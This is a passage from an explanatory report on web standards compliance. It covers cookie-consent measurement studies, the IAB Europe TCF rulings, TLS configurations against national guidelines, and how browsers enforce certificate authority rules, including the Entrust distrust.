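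The three columns also cover different sites, so a fairer comparison uses only the 590 sites where the crawler managed both to accept and to refuse. On 451 of them, refusing was followed by fewer tracker requests than accepting. On the other 139, almost a quarter, refusing was followed by as many requests or more, although some of these sites may have had no trackers in either case.

### Why the figures run from 2% to 98%

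The studies disagree mainly because they count different things.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | String breaks TCF rules after a refusal | 2.2% |
| Clarke and Mehrnezhad | No direct way to refuse, or a less prominent one | 50% |
| Smith and colleagues | Any tracking cookie after a refusal | 52.3% |
| Matte and colleagues | Pre-selected options, no way to refuse, or consent stored too early or wrongly | 54% |
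| Kancherla and colleagues | Advertising and analytics cookies still in use after withdrawal | 57.5% |
| Bouhoula and colleagues | Any analytics or advertising cookie after a refusal | 65.4% |
| Tang and colleagues | Any rejected, undeclared or contradictory cookie | 96% to 98% |

Smith and colleagues obtained both 2.2% and 52.3% from the same set of site visits. Bouhoula's result likewise rises from 65.4% to 90.2% if breaking any one of the GDPR requirements tested counts as failing. As with WCAG's 55 criteria, the more items a study checks, the fewer sites pass them all. ConsentChk checks every cookie and fails a site for a single undeclared one, even if that cookie does nothing that requires consent.

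Clarke and Mehrnezhad attribute the gap between their 50% and the older figures above 90% to differences in method, and don't take it as evidence that websites have improved. They call their figure a lower bound because they judged only the visible banner, but that holds only if their reading of the law is right. About a third of the banners had no direct way to refuse. Another 17% had a reject button that was less prominent than "accept", which may or may not make the consent invalid. A regulator's test can give a very different result. In December 2025 the ICO (2025), Britain's data protection authority, announced that over 95% of the country's top 1,000 sites had passed its checks.

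Results also depend on which websites a study samples. The 50 most popular sites tend to build their own banners, while less popular sites more often buy one from a platform. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) describes studies of banners as "extremely hard to rigorously compare" because of such differences.

Measurement error explains less of the spread. Tang and colleagues report a precision above 91%, so fewer than nine in 100 violations their tool flags are false alarms. Even if 9% of the flagged sites had no violations, the figure for Ireland would fall only from 96% to about 88%. Precision doesn't measure how many violations the tool misses.

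The other tools also make errors. Clarke and Mehrnezhad adapted BannerClick, an earlier program that detected banners with 99% accuracy when its makers checked it on 1,000 sites. Their crawler was less reliable at refusing cookies. It identified a reject button on 718 sites but completed the refusal on only 602, so the averages after refusal leave out the sites where refusing was hardest. Smith and colleagues relied on Cookiepedia, which has no category for many cookies because companies haven't described them, so their count of tracking cookies is probably too low.

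Smith's team also found a fault in the official tool for decoding strings. It accepted 62 invalid strings, including the plain text "cookie_banner_accepted", and reported that the visitor had consented to several purposes. The researchers removed these strings by hand, but anyone who relied on the tool would have wrongly counted them as consent.

### What IAB Europe checks

IAB Europe holds that businesses using the TCF are responsible for obeying the law, and that its own role is to make sure they implement the standard properly. A new consent platform must pass a validation of its banner and software before joining. IAB Europe's *TCF Compliance Report 2024* states that validation is "not a guarantee of legal compliance". Once platforms have joined, IAB Europe audits at least three commercial ones a month on live websites.

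In 2024, half of these audits found banners that did not properly tell visitors they could withdraw consent, and 42% found that withdrawing was harder than consenting. By 2025 that share had risen to 53%, according to PPC Land. IAB Europe opened 40 procedures against platforms in 2024. The platforms fixed every problem, and none was suspended.

The association also opened 269 procedures against vendors that year and temporarily suspended 23 of them. According to its breakdown, 252 of the procedures, including all those that led to suspensions, were opened because the web address for the vendor's privacy policy or list of cookies was missing or incorrect in its registration. Only 17 procedures concerned what vendors did on live websites or followed reports from outsiders, mostly about cookies set without consent. In 2025 the totals rose to 587 procedures and 41 suspensions, but according to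 PPC Land's breakdown, every suspension again concerned registration details.

Cost probably explains the imbalance. A crawler checks every vendor's web addresses each week, while the compliance team usually audits about fifteen vendors a month on live sites. Registration checks have some value, especially since 2025, when they began to catch vendors with inconsistent cookie declarations, but they still cannot show whether a vendor obeys a refusal.

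IAB Europe deserves credit for publishing its audit failures, and its programme does penalise members. But its figures don't contradict the researchers' findings, because the researchers mostly measured cookies while IAB Europe mostly checked banners and registrations. Its latest change to the standard, version 2.3, also concerns the signal. Each string must now list the vendors that the banner disclosed to the visitor, according to IAB Europe's *TCF 2025 Wrapped & What's Coming Up for the Year Ahead* (2026).

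### Who is responsible for the string?

In February 2022 the Belgian Data Protection Authority ruled that the TCF broke the GDPR, fined IAB Europe €250,000 and ordered it to produce an action plan. IAB Europe appealed, arguing that it had only set a standard. The Market Court, which hears such appeals in Belgium, referred the main legal questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

In March 2024, the Court of Justice held in *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* that a TC string is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as the visitor's IP address, as SCL's *CJEU issues ruling in IAB Europe referral* explains. The court also held that IAB Europe is a "joint controller", meaning it shares legal responsibility for how and why companies process the strings. That responsibility does not automatically extend to what websites and vendors do with personal data afterwards.

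The Market Court followed this reasoning on 14 May 2025. It upheld the fine but rejected the regulator's view that IAB Europe was also responsible for the later processing, according to Lewis Silkin's *Belgian Market Court upholds €250,000 fine against IAB* (2025). The ruling thus divides responsibility where the measurements show choices being lost, between the signal and the vendors' processing. A body that writes a voluntary standard can be liable for the signal it designed, and vendors are responsible if they ignore that signal.

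Both sides welcomed the decision. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who led the campaign against the TCF, said it exposed "sham consent popups", while IAB Europe stressed the limits the court had placed on its role. Engadget reported both reactions under the headline *Appeals court confirms that tracking-based online advertising is illegal in Europe*, which goes well beyond the ruling, since the case concerned one association's duties under one framework.

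The regulator approved the action plan in January 2023, and both IAB Europe and the original complainants appealed, according to the timeline in the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case*. The Market Court annulled the approval in January 2026, almost four years after the original ruling. Several of the plan's measures had assumed the wider responsibility that the court rejected in 2025, as IAB Europe (2026) explained in a statement on the ruling. The court sent the matter back to the regulator for a new decision, which left IAB Europe with a confirmed fine but no settled list of changes to make.

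## Why do web servers depart from official encryption guidance?

Administrators often keep their software's default encryption settings, and national agencies revise their guidance more slowly than browsers and servers change. These two causes account for most of the departures that researchers have traced, and few of those departures expose anyone's data. Outsiders can measure the departures because browsers and servers negotiate encryption through messages that anyone on the network can partly read.

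### What an operator has to choose

At the start of a connection, in an exchange called the handshake, the browser lists the methods it supports and the server picks from the list. The server's operator decides beforehand what it may pick. Three settings matter most:

- The protocol version. TLS 1.0 and 1.1, from 1999 and 2006, are obsolete and have known weaknesses. TLS 1.2 (2008) is safe if the operator configures it well, and TLS 1.3 (2018) leaves fewer ways to get it wrong.
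- The cipher suite, a set of algorithms that encrypts the data and detects tampering.
- The key-exchange group, usually an elliptic curve, which supplies the mathematics for working out a shared secret key without sending it. P-256 and P-384 are curves that NIST has standardised. Curve25519 is a popular alternative, and X25519 is the key exchange built on it.

*An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (Simoiu, Nguyen and Durumeric, 2021) counted more than 360 ciphers and 44 curves that an operator could choose from in early 2020. Many of these options are insecure, but operators keep some old ones so that people with old devices can still connect. National agencies publish guidelines to narrow the choice. *Guidelines for the Selection, Configuration, and Use of Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (McKay and Cooper, 2019) sets out NIST's rules for American federal agencies, and other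 organisations may choose to follow them.

### One server, several verdicts

Germenia and colleagues give a worked example of a server that offers TLS 1.1 and TLS 1.3. The German guideline for federal systems forbids 1.1, requires 1.2 and recommends 1.3. The administrator therefore has to turn off 1.1 and turn on 1.2, and should keep 1.3.

Other guidelines give different instructions for the same server. The American row below is based on McKay and Cooper's text, and the other rows are based on Germenia and colleagues' ratings.

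| Guideline | TLS 1.1 | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 | Absolute rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, federal systems | Must turn off | Must turn on | Should keep | 2 |
| Germany, public-facing systems | Should turn off | Should turn on | Should keep | 0 |
| France | Must turn off | Optional | Should keep | 1 |
| Italy | Should turn off | Must turn on | Must keep | 1 |
| United States, public-facing systems | Should turn off | Should turn on | Must keep | 0 |

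The guidelines differ in strictness, but Germenia and colleagues found no item that one requires and another forbids. A sufficiently strict configuration could therefore satisfy every absolute rule.

### Fifty-six ministries

The same researchers tested the websites of 56 ministries and government departments in Germany, France, Italy and the United States, each against its own country's guideline. They chose these sites because they expected ministries to conform better than, say, small towns. Of these, 42 (75%) broke at least one absolute requirement, 12 departed only from recommendations, and two conformed fully. A bachelor's thesis at Paderborn University, *Evaluation of TLS server configuration compatibility to BSI TR-02102-2*, reports that none of the million most popular sites followed every German and American recommendation.

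The 75% figure combines very different results across countries. All 26 French and American sites broke an absolute requirement, as did 15 of the 16 German ones, but only one of the 14 Italian sites did. The Italian sites probably conformed more often because their guideline requires less, not because their administrators were more careful. It is less specific and doesn't cover certificates, the files that prove a site's identity. The researchers note that the Italian sites used the same default values as the American ones and would do equally badly under the American guideline.

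Germenia and colleagues traced the failures to a few causes.

**Software defaults.** All 11 French sites offered an old family of RSA signatures that the French guideline has forbidden since 2020. OpenSSL, the encryption library many web servers use, enables these signatures by default.

**Rules that change on a set date.** Fourteen of the 16 German sites used 2048-bit keys for one of two purposes. The German guideline had recommended both uses, then forbade one from January 2023 and the other from January 2024. A server could therefore comply on 31 December and break the rule the next day with no change to its settings. The researchers suspect that administrators missed the change because the agency had announced it in advance and did not issue a new edition when it took effect.

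**A closed list.** OpenSSL's defaults probably also explain why fourteen American departments offered ChaCha20-Poly1305, which is missing from NIST's list of permitted methods.

The researchers inferred these causes from the settings and did not interview administrators. Some of the ministries may have considered the rules and decided not to follow them.

### What earlier studies found about defaults and skill

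Older experiments make the explanation from defaults more plausible because they show how hard it is to configure a server well by hand. In December 2015, Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, asked 28 students with security training to set up encryption on an Apache web server and make the server as secure as possible. The students had two hours, and seventeen of them had already worked as system administrators.

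Four participants never got a valid configuration working. Most of the others earned a B on an A-to-F scale taken from a free test by the security company Qualys. The paper reports four A grades in one place and a quarter of the 24 valid configurations, or six, in another. Participants switched between online tutorials of uneven quality and worried that stronger settings would shut out old browsers. Two of them protected their private keys with the passphrases "abc123" and "pass". A two-hour session with students is not much like running a ministry's website, but seven professional auditors told the researchers that they often saw similarly weak configurations in their work.

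Real administrators can retest and correct their settings, although few seem to do so. *The Struggle is Real* (Tiefenau and von Zezschwitz, 2018) collected results from the Qualys test for 77 days in late 2017 and found no repeated testing for about 92% of some 144,000 domains. Among domains tested more than once, the share with some kind of A grade rose from 64% after two tests to nearly 75% after six. Retesting may have led administrators to improve those servers, or careful administrators may retest more.

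Simoiu and colleagues' study shows the effect of defaults on a larger scale. They scanned 678,000 popular websites in September 2019 and graded nearly 90% of them as secure, largely because big hosting companies choose the settings for their customers. A single configuration at Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, accounted for 52% of the A grades. But 57% of the sites with a unique configuration, presumably set up by hand, were insecure.

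An operator working alone had few good default settings or online recommendations to start from. The researchers installed the two most popular web servers, Apache and Nginx, on four releases of the Ubuntu operating system. None of the 11 distinct default configurations earned an A, though the newest ones earned a B. Only 7.3% of the recommendations the researchers found through Google would have produced an A, and 89% included TLS 1.0. By contrast, 99% of sites running Caddy, a web server with secure default settings, earned an A, although people who choose Caddy may already know more about security than other operators.

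Defaults could still explain some departures from the guidance, even though only 1.7% of the sites in the study used an Ubuntu default unchanged. Most operators had changed something, but not necessarily everything. An administrator can carefully choose the protocol versions and never look at the list of signature algorithms, which is the kind of setting where the French ministries departed from the guidance.

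### Fifty million connections

Germenia's team had probed servers to find everything each one would accept. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (Brum, Franzil and colleagues, 2026) instead examines what servers chose in 50.7 million handshakes, recorded over two weeks in October 2025 as people and machines at an Italian research institute connected to outside servers. It compares each server's choice of version, cipher suite and group with the French, German, Italian and American guidelines. About 14% of the connections fell outside the French guideline and 80% fell outside the American one.

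The table shows how often servers made the choices behind these figures, along with some rarer, more dangerous ones. The rows overlap because, for example, one connection can use both TLS 1.2 and X25519.

| What the server chose | Connections | Share | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 key exchange | 25.9 million | 51% | None against today's computers |
| TLS 1.2 | 9.5 million | 19% | Depends on the configuration |
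| X25519MLKEM768, a post-quantum key exchange | 6.8 million | 13.5% | None |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 encryption | 0.56 million | 1.1% | None |
| An old suite using RSA, CBC and SHA-1 | 47,130 | 0.09% | Several attacks |
| TLS 1.0 or 1.1 | 5,612 | 0.01% | Several attacks |
| Suites with the broken RC4 cipher or no identity check | 862 | 0.002% | Severe |

The dangerous choices are rare, partly because the main browsers have stopped accepting the oldest versions. Nearly all of the French 14% comes from X25519MLKEM768, which none of the four guidelines mentions. (The paper's text implies that the French guideline rejects TLS 1.2. That can't be how the team calculated the figure, because TLS 1.2 alone accounts for 19% of the connections.)

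The results cover one institute, whose staff may visit an unusual mix of sites. Most of the servers also did not have to follow any of the four guidelines. For example, a Californian company whose server departs from French guidance has not broken a rule that applied to it.

### What the American guideline requires

The 80% figure depends heavily on how the researchers read NIST's guideline, and they appear to have misread it on one point by counting TLS 1.2 as outside it. McKay and Cooper require support for TLS 1.3 from January 2024, but say that servers offering it "should be configured to use TLS 1.2 as well". An operator may turn off 1.2 if no visitor needs it. NIST (2026) reads the guideline the same way. When it requested comments on the guideline in May, it asked whether there was a strong reason to keep recommending TLS 1.2.

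The case against Curve25519 is stronger but less explicit than the case against ChaCha20-Poly1305. McKay and Cooper require servers to support at least one of P-256 and P-384, refer readers to another NIST publication for further curves, and never name Curve25519. A server could support P-256, as required, and still choose Curve25519 for most visitors. A recorded handshake shows only the curve chosen, so one that uses Curve25519 doesn't show whether the server also supports P-256. But the guideline also restricts servers to algorithms that NIST has approved, and NIST has not approved X25519, the key exchange method that uses Curve25519. In 2017 NIST announced that it would consider approving X25519, in a notice reprinted by Asia Pacific Security Magazine. In 2025 it declined, despite several public requests, because it regarded new methods of this kind as secondary to the move to post-quantum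 cryptography.

The counts that Brum and colleagues published allow a rough recalculation under other readings.

| What counts as acceptable under the American guideline | Connections outside it |
|---|---|
| Brum and colleagues' reading | 80% |
| TLS 1.2 as well | About 65% |
| TLS 1.2 and X25519 | About 15% |
| TLS 1.2, X25519 and X25519MLKEM768 | Under 2% |

NIST's text best supports the figure of 65%, which is still a large majority. Almost all of those connections have no known weakness.

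Germenia and colleagues' study has the same problem, because the two teams share two authors and used the same dataset of requirements. It labels TLS 1.2 "not recommended" for American sites and treats the old RSA signatures as forbidden to American agencies from January 2024. McKay and Cooper accept signatures of that family on certificates, and the transition period in their appendix concerns a different use of RSA. Neither label changes the finding that 75% of the ministries broke an absolute rule, because every American site also broke the rules on protocol extensions. But even specialists who turned the guideline into a checklist seem to have got parts of it wrong, and an ordinary administrator is unlikely to do better.

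The guideline also lets agencies depart from any of its rules if they assess and accept the risks, so even its absolute requirements work much like a SHOULD in RFC 2119.

### Guidance older than the methods it covers

Anyone who records encrypted traffic today could decrypt it later if someone builds a large enough quantum computer. X25519MLKEM768 protects against this by combining X25519 with ML-KEM, an algorithm designed to resist quantum computers. An attacker would have to break both to read the traffic.

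NIST standardised ML-KEM in 2024, but its TLS guideline dates from 2019 and doesn't mention the algorithm. Chrome and Firefox added support for ML-KEM in 2024 without waiting for a new edition of the guideline. The specification for the combined method, Westerbaan and Stebila's *Post-quantum hybrid ECDHE-MLKEM Key Agreement for TLSv1.3* (2025), was still an IETF draft a month after Brum's team recorded nearly seven million connections using the method. The IETF has since approved the specification. By June 2026 the method protected about 70% of the web requests that Cloudflare handled, according to *Comments on SP 800-52 Rev. 2 (Guidelines for TLS)* (2026), a letter to NIST from cryptographers at the telecoms company Ericsson.

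In its letter, Ericsson also notes that the websites of the White House, the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI all depart from the guideline by supporting X25519 and ChaCha20-Poly1305. NIST's own website departs from it in another way. McKay and Cooper require servers to use certificates from an issuer that publishes each certificate's status through OCSP, a service that lets browsers check whether the issuer has cancelled a certificate. NIST's certificate comes from Let's Encrypt, which has shut down its OCSP service. The cryptographers suggest relaxing the rule because the web is moving away from OCSP.

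*Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah et al., 2018) found the same pattern in 319 billion connections made between 2012 and 2018. Browsers and other programs were quick to adopt new algorithms and slow to drop old ones. A guideline that an agency revises every few years will therefore tend to miss the newest methods, while some servers keep using methods it banned long ago.

NIST expects to revise the guideline, and one reply to its request for comments, signed "Ekr" (2026), described it as "in fairly bad need of revision". Other agencies have already published newer guidelines, such as the Dutch agency's *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Security guidelines version 2025-05* (2025). NIST's refusal to spend time on X25519 is easier to defend than the age of its guideline, because a large enough quantum computer could break X25519 as well as the curves that NIST already approves.

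Agencies also have good reason to be cautious. More than 45,000 of the recorded connections used an early, now obsolete draft of the post-quantum method. Another 62,000 used Facebook's own variant of a draft of TLS 1.3, which has no publicly known flaw but has had less outside scrutiny than the final standard. An agency that had endorsed either would now have to withdraw its advice.

### What counts as a failure?

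When guidelines disagree or are out of date, readers can't infer much about a connection's safety from the label "non-conforming". The label means only that a setting differs from one edition of one guideline, as someone interpreted it. A survey would be more useful if it named the edition and the date, checked whether the guideline applies to the server's operator, and reported settings with known attacks separately from settings that are merely newer than the guideline.

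A server can also fail a conformance check by using a method that the guideline leaves out but doesn't forbid. The Italian guideline explicitly leaves recommendations on post-quantum methods to a future update, once a final standard exists. Brum and colleagues still count the post-quantum method X25519MLKEM768 as non-conforming, because they define conformance as using a value that the guideline recommends. To pass their check, an administrator would have to turn the method off, which would remove the traffic's protection against future quantum computers.

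None of this excuses the connections with no identity check, or what Germenia and colleagues found in 2024: more than 170,000 websites still vulnerable to Heartbleed, an attack discovered ten years earlier. A headline rate of 75% or 80% makes such cases harder to find, because it mixes them with thousands or millions of harmless ones.

The choice of rules would matter even more if they were enforced automatically. Brum and colleagues built TLSGatekeeper, a tool that can block any connection outside a chosen guideline. If their institute had used it to enforce the American guideline as they read it, the tool would have blocked four in five connections, including nearly seven million with post-quantum protection. It would have done so to stop the fewer than 1% of connections that had a known weakness.

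## What happens when browsers and other gatekeepers refuse non-conforming systems?

Most website owners act quickly when browsers are about to refuse their sites, but far fewer act when someone tells them about a fault. Zeng, Li and colleagues measured both reactions in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*. They emailed the owners of sites with faults such as outdated encryption, and after 56 days between 7% and 34% of the sites had fixed them, depending on the fault. When browsers were about to reject certificates from the company Symantec, about 90% of the affected sites replaced theirs within 40 days. The browsers acted as gatekeepers, meaning parties whose refusal to connect to, list, buy or insure a system is worse for its maker than conforming would be.

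### How a browser decides whom to trust

Encrypting a connection does little to protect a visitor if the website is an impostor. A certificate guards against this by tying a website's name to its encryption key. Certificate authorities, the organisations that issue certificates, include companies, charities and public bodies.

1. A site's owner asks an authority for a certificate and proves control of the site's name, for example by placing a particular file on the site.
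2. The authority signs the certificate, usually with an intermediate certificate that its own "root" certificate vouches for.
3. Each browser relies on a list of roots that its maker trusts, called a root store.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser follows the signatures back to a root. If the root is not on the list, the browser shows a full-page warning instead of the site.

A certificate authority can sign certificates for nearly any website, so one careless authority endangers them all. In 2011 attackers obtained forged certificates from DigiNotar, which became the first authority that browsers removed, according to *Mission Accomplished?* by Amann, Gasser and colleagues. Browsers also removed the Chinese authority CNNIC, which in 2015 gave signing powers to a company that used them to forge certificates for Google's sites, according to a timeline by the certificate company SSLMate.

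The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets the rules for authorities in a standard called the Baseline Requirements. The Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* states that the rules are not mandatory until software makers adopt and enforce them. Browser makers have done so, and an authority that breaks the rules can lose its place in their root stores.

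### Public logs and automated checkers

Browser makers can enforce the rules because they can see nearly every certificate. Before issuing one, an authority normally sends a preliminary version to public logs run by independent parties. Each log returns a signed promise to include it, and the authority puts these promises in the final certificate for browsers to check. According to *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024), it is safe to assume that any certificate a browser receives is in at least one log.

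A log computes a short fingerprint, or hash, of each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs, level by level, until one remains. Changing an old entry would change this final hash, so anyone who kept an earlier copy of it could detect the tampering.

*Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, by Kumar, Wang and colleagues, introduces ZLint, a program that checks certificates automatically. It runs 220 tests, each based on a clause in the Baseline Requirements or a related internet standard. It reports a broken MUST as an error and an ignored SHOULD as a warning, and applies each rule only to certificates issued after the rule took effect. Like a WCAG scanner, it can check only some requirements. It can't determine, for instance, whether the authority really checked who controlled the site.

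Checkers also make mistakes. Two software faults caused an early version of *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* to wrongly report high error rates for seven certificate authorities, according to the paper's errata.

### Why the error rate fell

The share of certificates with errors fell from 12.4% in 2012 to 0.02% in 2017.

| Year | Certificates | Certificates with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
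| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

Up to 2015 the authorities greatly reduced their mistakes, and the number of faulty certificates fell by seven-eighths. After 2015 it fell by only a third, while the total number of certificates grew almost fifteenfold. Most of the later improvement in the error rate therefore came from the growth in correct certificates. Many of these came from Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues certificates free and automatically. By July 2017 it had issued 61% of all valid certificates, and only 13 of its 37 million contained errors.

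Many small authorities did much worse. Nearly half of the organisations in the study had errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and 18 had errors in every one. Most had issued fewer than 1,000 certificates, so they barely affect the overall rate, although browsers trusted them too.

Browsers had begun removing large authorities with poor records. The study includes 16 organisations that had each issued more than 100,000 certificates. Five of the six with the highest error rates belonged to Symantec or WoSign, which browsers had moved to distrust. The correlation between error rate and removal was 0.71, or 0.58 when the researchers grouped organisations by parent company. These figures rest on only two companies, and browsers did not remove either solely for errors of this kind. The study found no such correlation among small authorities. Participants on the main public mailing list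 on the subject rarely discussed them, so many had little reason to fear removal.

### A rule to check before issuing

Errors continued after 2017. Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, counted 136 open compliance incidents between January and 20 May 2024, compared with 79 between October 2023 and the start of February. These counts include late reports and paperwork failures, and one incident can involve one certificate or thousands, so they can't be used to extend the table above.

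Since 15 March 2025, authorities have had to run an automated check on every certificate before issuing it. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-75* (2024) records that all 25 authorities and all three browser makers that voted supported the rule. Free checkers had existed for years by then, which helps explain the unanimous vote.

The rule may have a loophole. In a CA/Browser Forum (2024) discussion of the draft, Rob Stradling asked whether an authority that ran a checker and ignored its findings would still comply. Zacharopoulos (2024), who had proposed the ballot, replied that he would welcome wording to close the gap but "couldn't come up with anything". The gap matters less than it would in most standards because a faulty certificate still breaks the rules and still appears in a public log. Mozilla's *CA/Required or Recommended Practices* says Mozilla generally treats any breach of the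 Baseline Requirements as misissuance, whatever checks the authority ran.

### How Entrust lost the browsers' trust

Entrust, an American security company, had been a certificate authority for more than two decades. It issued many "extended validation" certificates, for which an authority also checks the customer's legal identity, to banks, airlines and governments. In September 2023 a new edition of the Baseline Requirements discouraged authorities from including in their certificates a link to the document that describes the authority's practices. Entrust removed the link from its extended validation certificates, although the separate rules for those certificates still required it.

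On 4 March 2024 Ryan Dickson, who worked on Chrome's root store but wrote in a personal capacity, reported more than ten certificates without the link. Entrust confirmed the fault the next day. Its own checkers had missed the fault, and it planned to add pkilint, a checker that could detect it, later. Van Brouwershaven posted the company's report, *Entrust* (2024), on Mozilla's public bug tracker, where anyone could question it.

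The Baseline Requirements required Entrust to revoke the certificates (declare them invalid) within five days. Entrust refused and kept issuing certificates without the link. It argued that the missing link harmed nobody, that browsers could find the information elsewhere, and that replacing more than 24,000 certificates would burden thousands of customers for the sake of a principle. It also proposed changing the rule.

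Commenters replied that Entrust could put the link back until the rule changed, and that another authority had revoked 2.7 million certificates in five days. One asked what would happen if attackers stole the keys behind all 24,000 certificates, since the rules would then allow only 24 hours to revoke them. That question was the best argument for strict enforcement, because a harmless fault had shown that Entrust might be unable to cope with a dangerous one.

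Entrust eventually agreed to revoke the certificates, but was slow to do it. By 1 May it had revoked about 55% of the 26,668 affected, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). The scrutiny also exposed other faults and a history of late revocations, and Wilson (2024), who manages Mozilla's root store, gave the company until 7 June to present a credible plan.

On 27 June, before Mozilla had reached a decision, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Mozilla followed on 31 July. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) wrote that Entrust's latest promises were "not meaningfully different" from those it had made in 2020 and broken.

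Chrome stopped trusting Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and Firefox stopped trusting those issued after 30 November. Older certificates kept working until they expired, so site owners had time to switch. Even so, Ayer (2024) warned of side effects in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, because many programs other than Firefox reuse Mozilla's list of trusted certificate authorities.

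Entrust's chief executive accepted much of the criticism in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024), writing that the company had misread the rules and given customers extensions they did not allow. In January 2025, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, for an undisclosed sum, and presented the sale as a way to concentrate on other products (Entrust, 2025). Sectigo (2025) reported in September that it had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system.

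### Does the threat of refusal do the work?

Zeng and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does, although they did not test refusal on its own. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly chose which owners of faulty sites to notify. Notices raised the share of sites that fixed their faults by less than ten percentage points. Changing the wording or translating the message made no significant difference.

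The Symantec experiment began with 715 sites that still used affected certificates in March 2018, a month before browsers were due to show warnings. The researchers notified the owners of 665 sites and left the other 50 as a control group. Between 30% and 40% of the sites replaced their certificates before the notices went out. At the end of the experiment, about 12% of the sites in each group had still not replaced them, so the notices made no detectable difference.

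The gap between 7–34% and 90% overstates the effect of refusal. Google and others had publicised the Symantec deadline widely. All 715 sites had also signed up for Google's service for site owners, and such sites were more likely to fix faults even when nobody notified them. Replacing a certificate is also easier than turning off old encryption methods, which can shut out customers with old devices. But these differences probably don't explain the whole gap, because the faults in the main experiment had been well known for years and most owners didn't fix them even after a direct message.

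### Old encryption and the spread of HTTPS

Browsers' refusal of TLS 1.0 and 1.1 finished a change that was already well under way. In 2012, 90% of the connections that Kotzias and colleagues recorded used TLS 1.0, but by early 2018, 90% used TLS 1.2. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla didn't announce their joint plan to drop the old versions until October 2018, so it can't have caused the earlier shift, though it did give the remaining sites a deadline.

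The spread of encrypted websites, whose addresses begin with HTTPS, is harder to explain because three pressures overlapped:

- **Search ranking.** In August 2014 Google began giving encrypted sites a slight advantage in search results.
- **Free certificates.** Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, which removed the price of a certificate and much of the work.
- **Browser warnings.** In January 2017 Chrome began labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers. It extended the label to all unencrypted pages in July 2018.

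The number of certificates in Kumar's data rose from 3.6 million to 7 million in the year after the ranking change, then rose sevenfold in 2016. The larger jump came after free certificates arrived and before Chrome's first labels, which suggests that price and automation were the main causes at that stage. But Google had announced the labels in September 2016, so some site owners may have acted early. Certificate counts also exaggerate the growth in encrypted sites. A Let's Encrypt certificate lasts only 90 days, so one site needs several a year, and public logs were making more certificates visible to researchers.

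The labels may have mattered more for sites whose owners saw no need for encryption even when it was free. No figure here isolates that effect or the effect of search ranking. Let's Encrypt's lasting importance is clearer, since it held 67.5% of the SSL certificate authority market in November 2026, according to W3Techs' *Market share yearly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026). Like the secure defaults of some web servers, Let's Encrypt made conforming easier than not conforming.

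### Standards that nobody could enforce

Three other web standards asked for good behaviour that no browser or website could verify.

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which W3C published in 2002, let a website describe its privacy policy in code. Microsoft's Internet Explorer blocked some cookies from outside companies unless they came with a short P3P summary. The browser could check that a summary was there but not that it was true, so some companies got their cookies accepted by sending meaningless ones. Internet Explorer accepted Google's, which contained the words "This is not a P3P policy!"

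Do Not Track was a browser setting that sent websites a request not to track the visitor. Browsers had no way to check what a company did with the data on its own servers, and no major browser refused to load sites that ignored the request. Advertisers therefore had little to lose by continuing to track people. W3C closed its working group in January 2019 without a finished standard, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025. Some laws now give similar signals legal force.

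A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that crawlers (automated programs) should not visit. The convention dates from 1994, and its 2022 specification states that the rules are not a form of access control. Established search engines largely obeyed the rules, partly because they needed websites' goodwill and websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. A crawler that collects text for an AI system may send few visitors back, so its operator has less to lose by offending a site.

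A crawler can also hide its identity. In August 2025 Cloudflare set up new sites that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to exclude all crawlers. It reported that the AI search company Perplexity could still answer questions about their contents, and that some of the visits came from a crawler posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed this. The test covered only one company, so it can't show how common such evasion is. Cloudflare responded by blocking the crawler on its customers' behalf, so that keeping it out no longer relied on the crawler obeying robots.txt.

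### What a gatekeeper needs

A simple model helps to explain why certificates turned out differently. Suppose conforming costs an implementer *c*, being refused would cost it *L*, and it expects refusal with probability *p*. It has a financial reason to conform if

*c* < *p* × *L*

If the gatekeeper can't detect a failure, *p* is close to zero. Dickson could spot Entrust's missing link from outside the company. Internet Explorer couldn't detect a false privacy summary, so lying carried almost no risk.

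Refusal must also hurt the implementer more than the gatekeeper. A browser that blocks too many sites annoys its own users, and implementers know this. Stark, Sleevi and colleagues explain in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* that browsers could not require public logging of certificates for all sites at once because doing so risked breaking many of them. In March 2020 Mozilla briefly restored TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in Firefox so that people could reach government sites with information about the pandemic.

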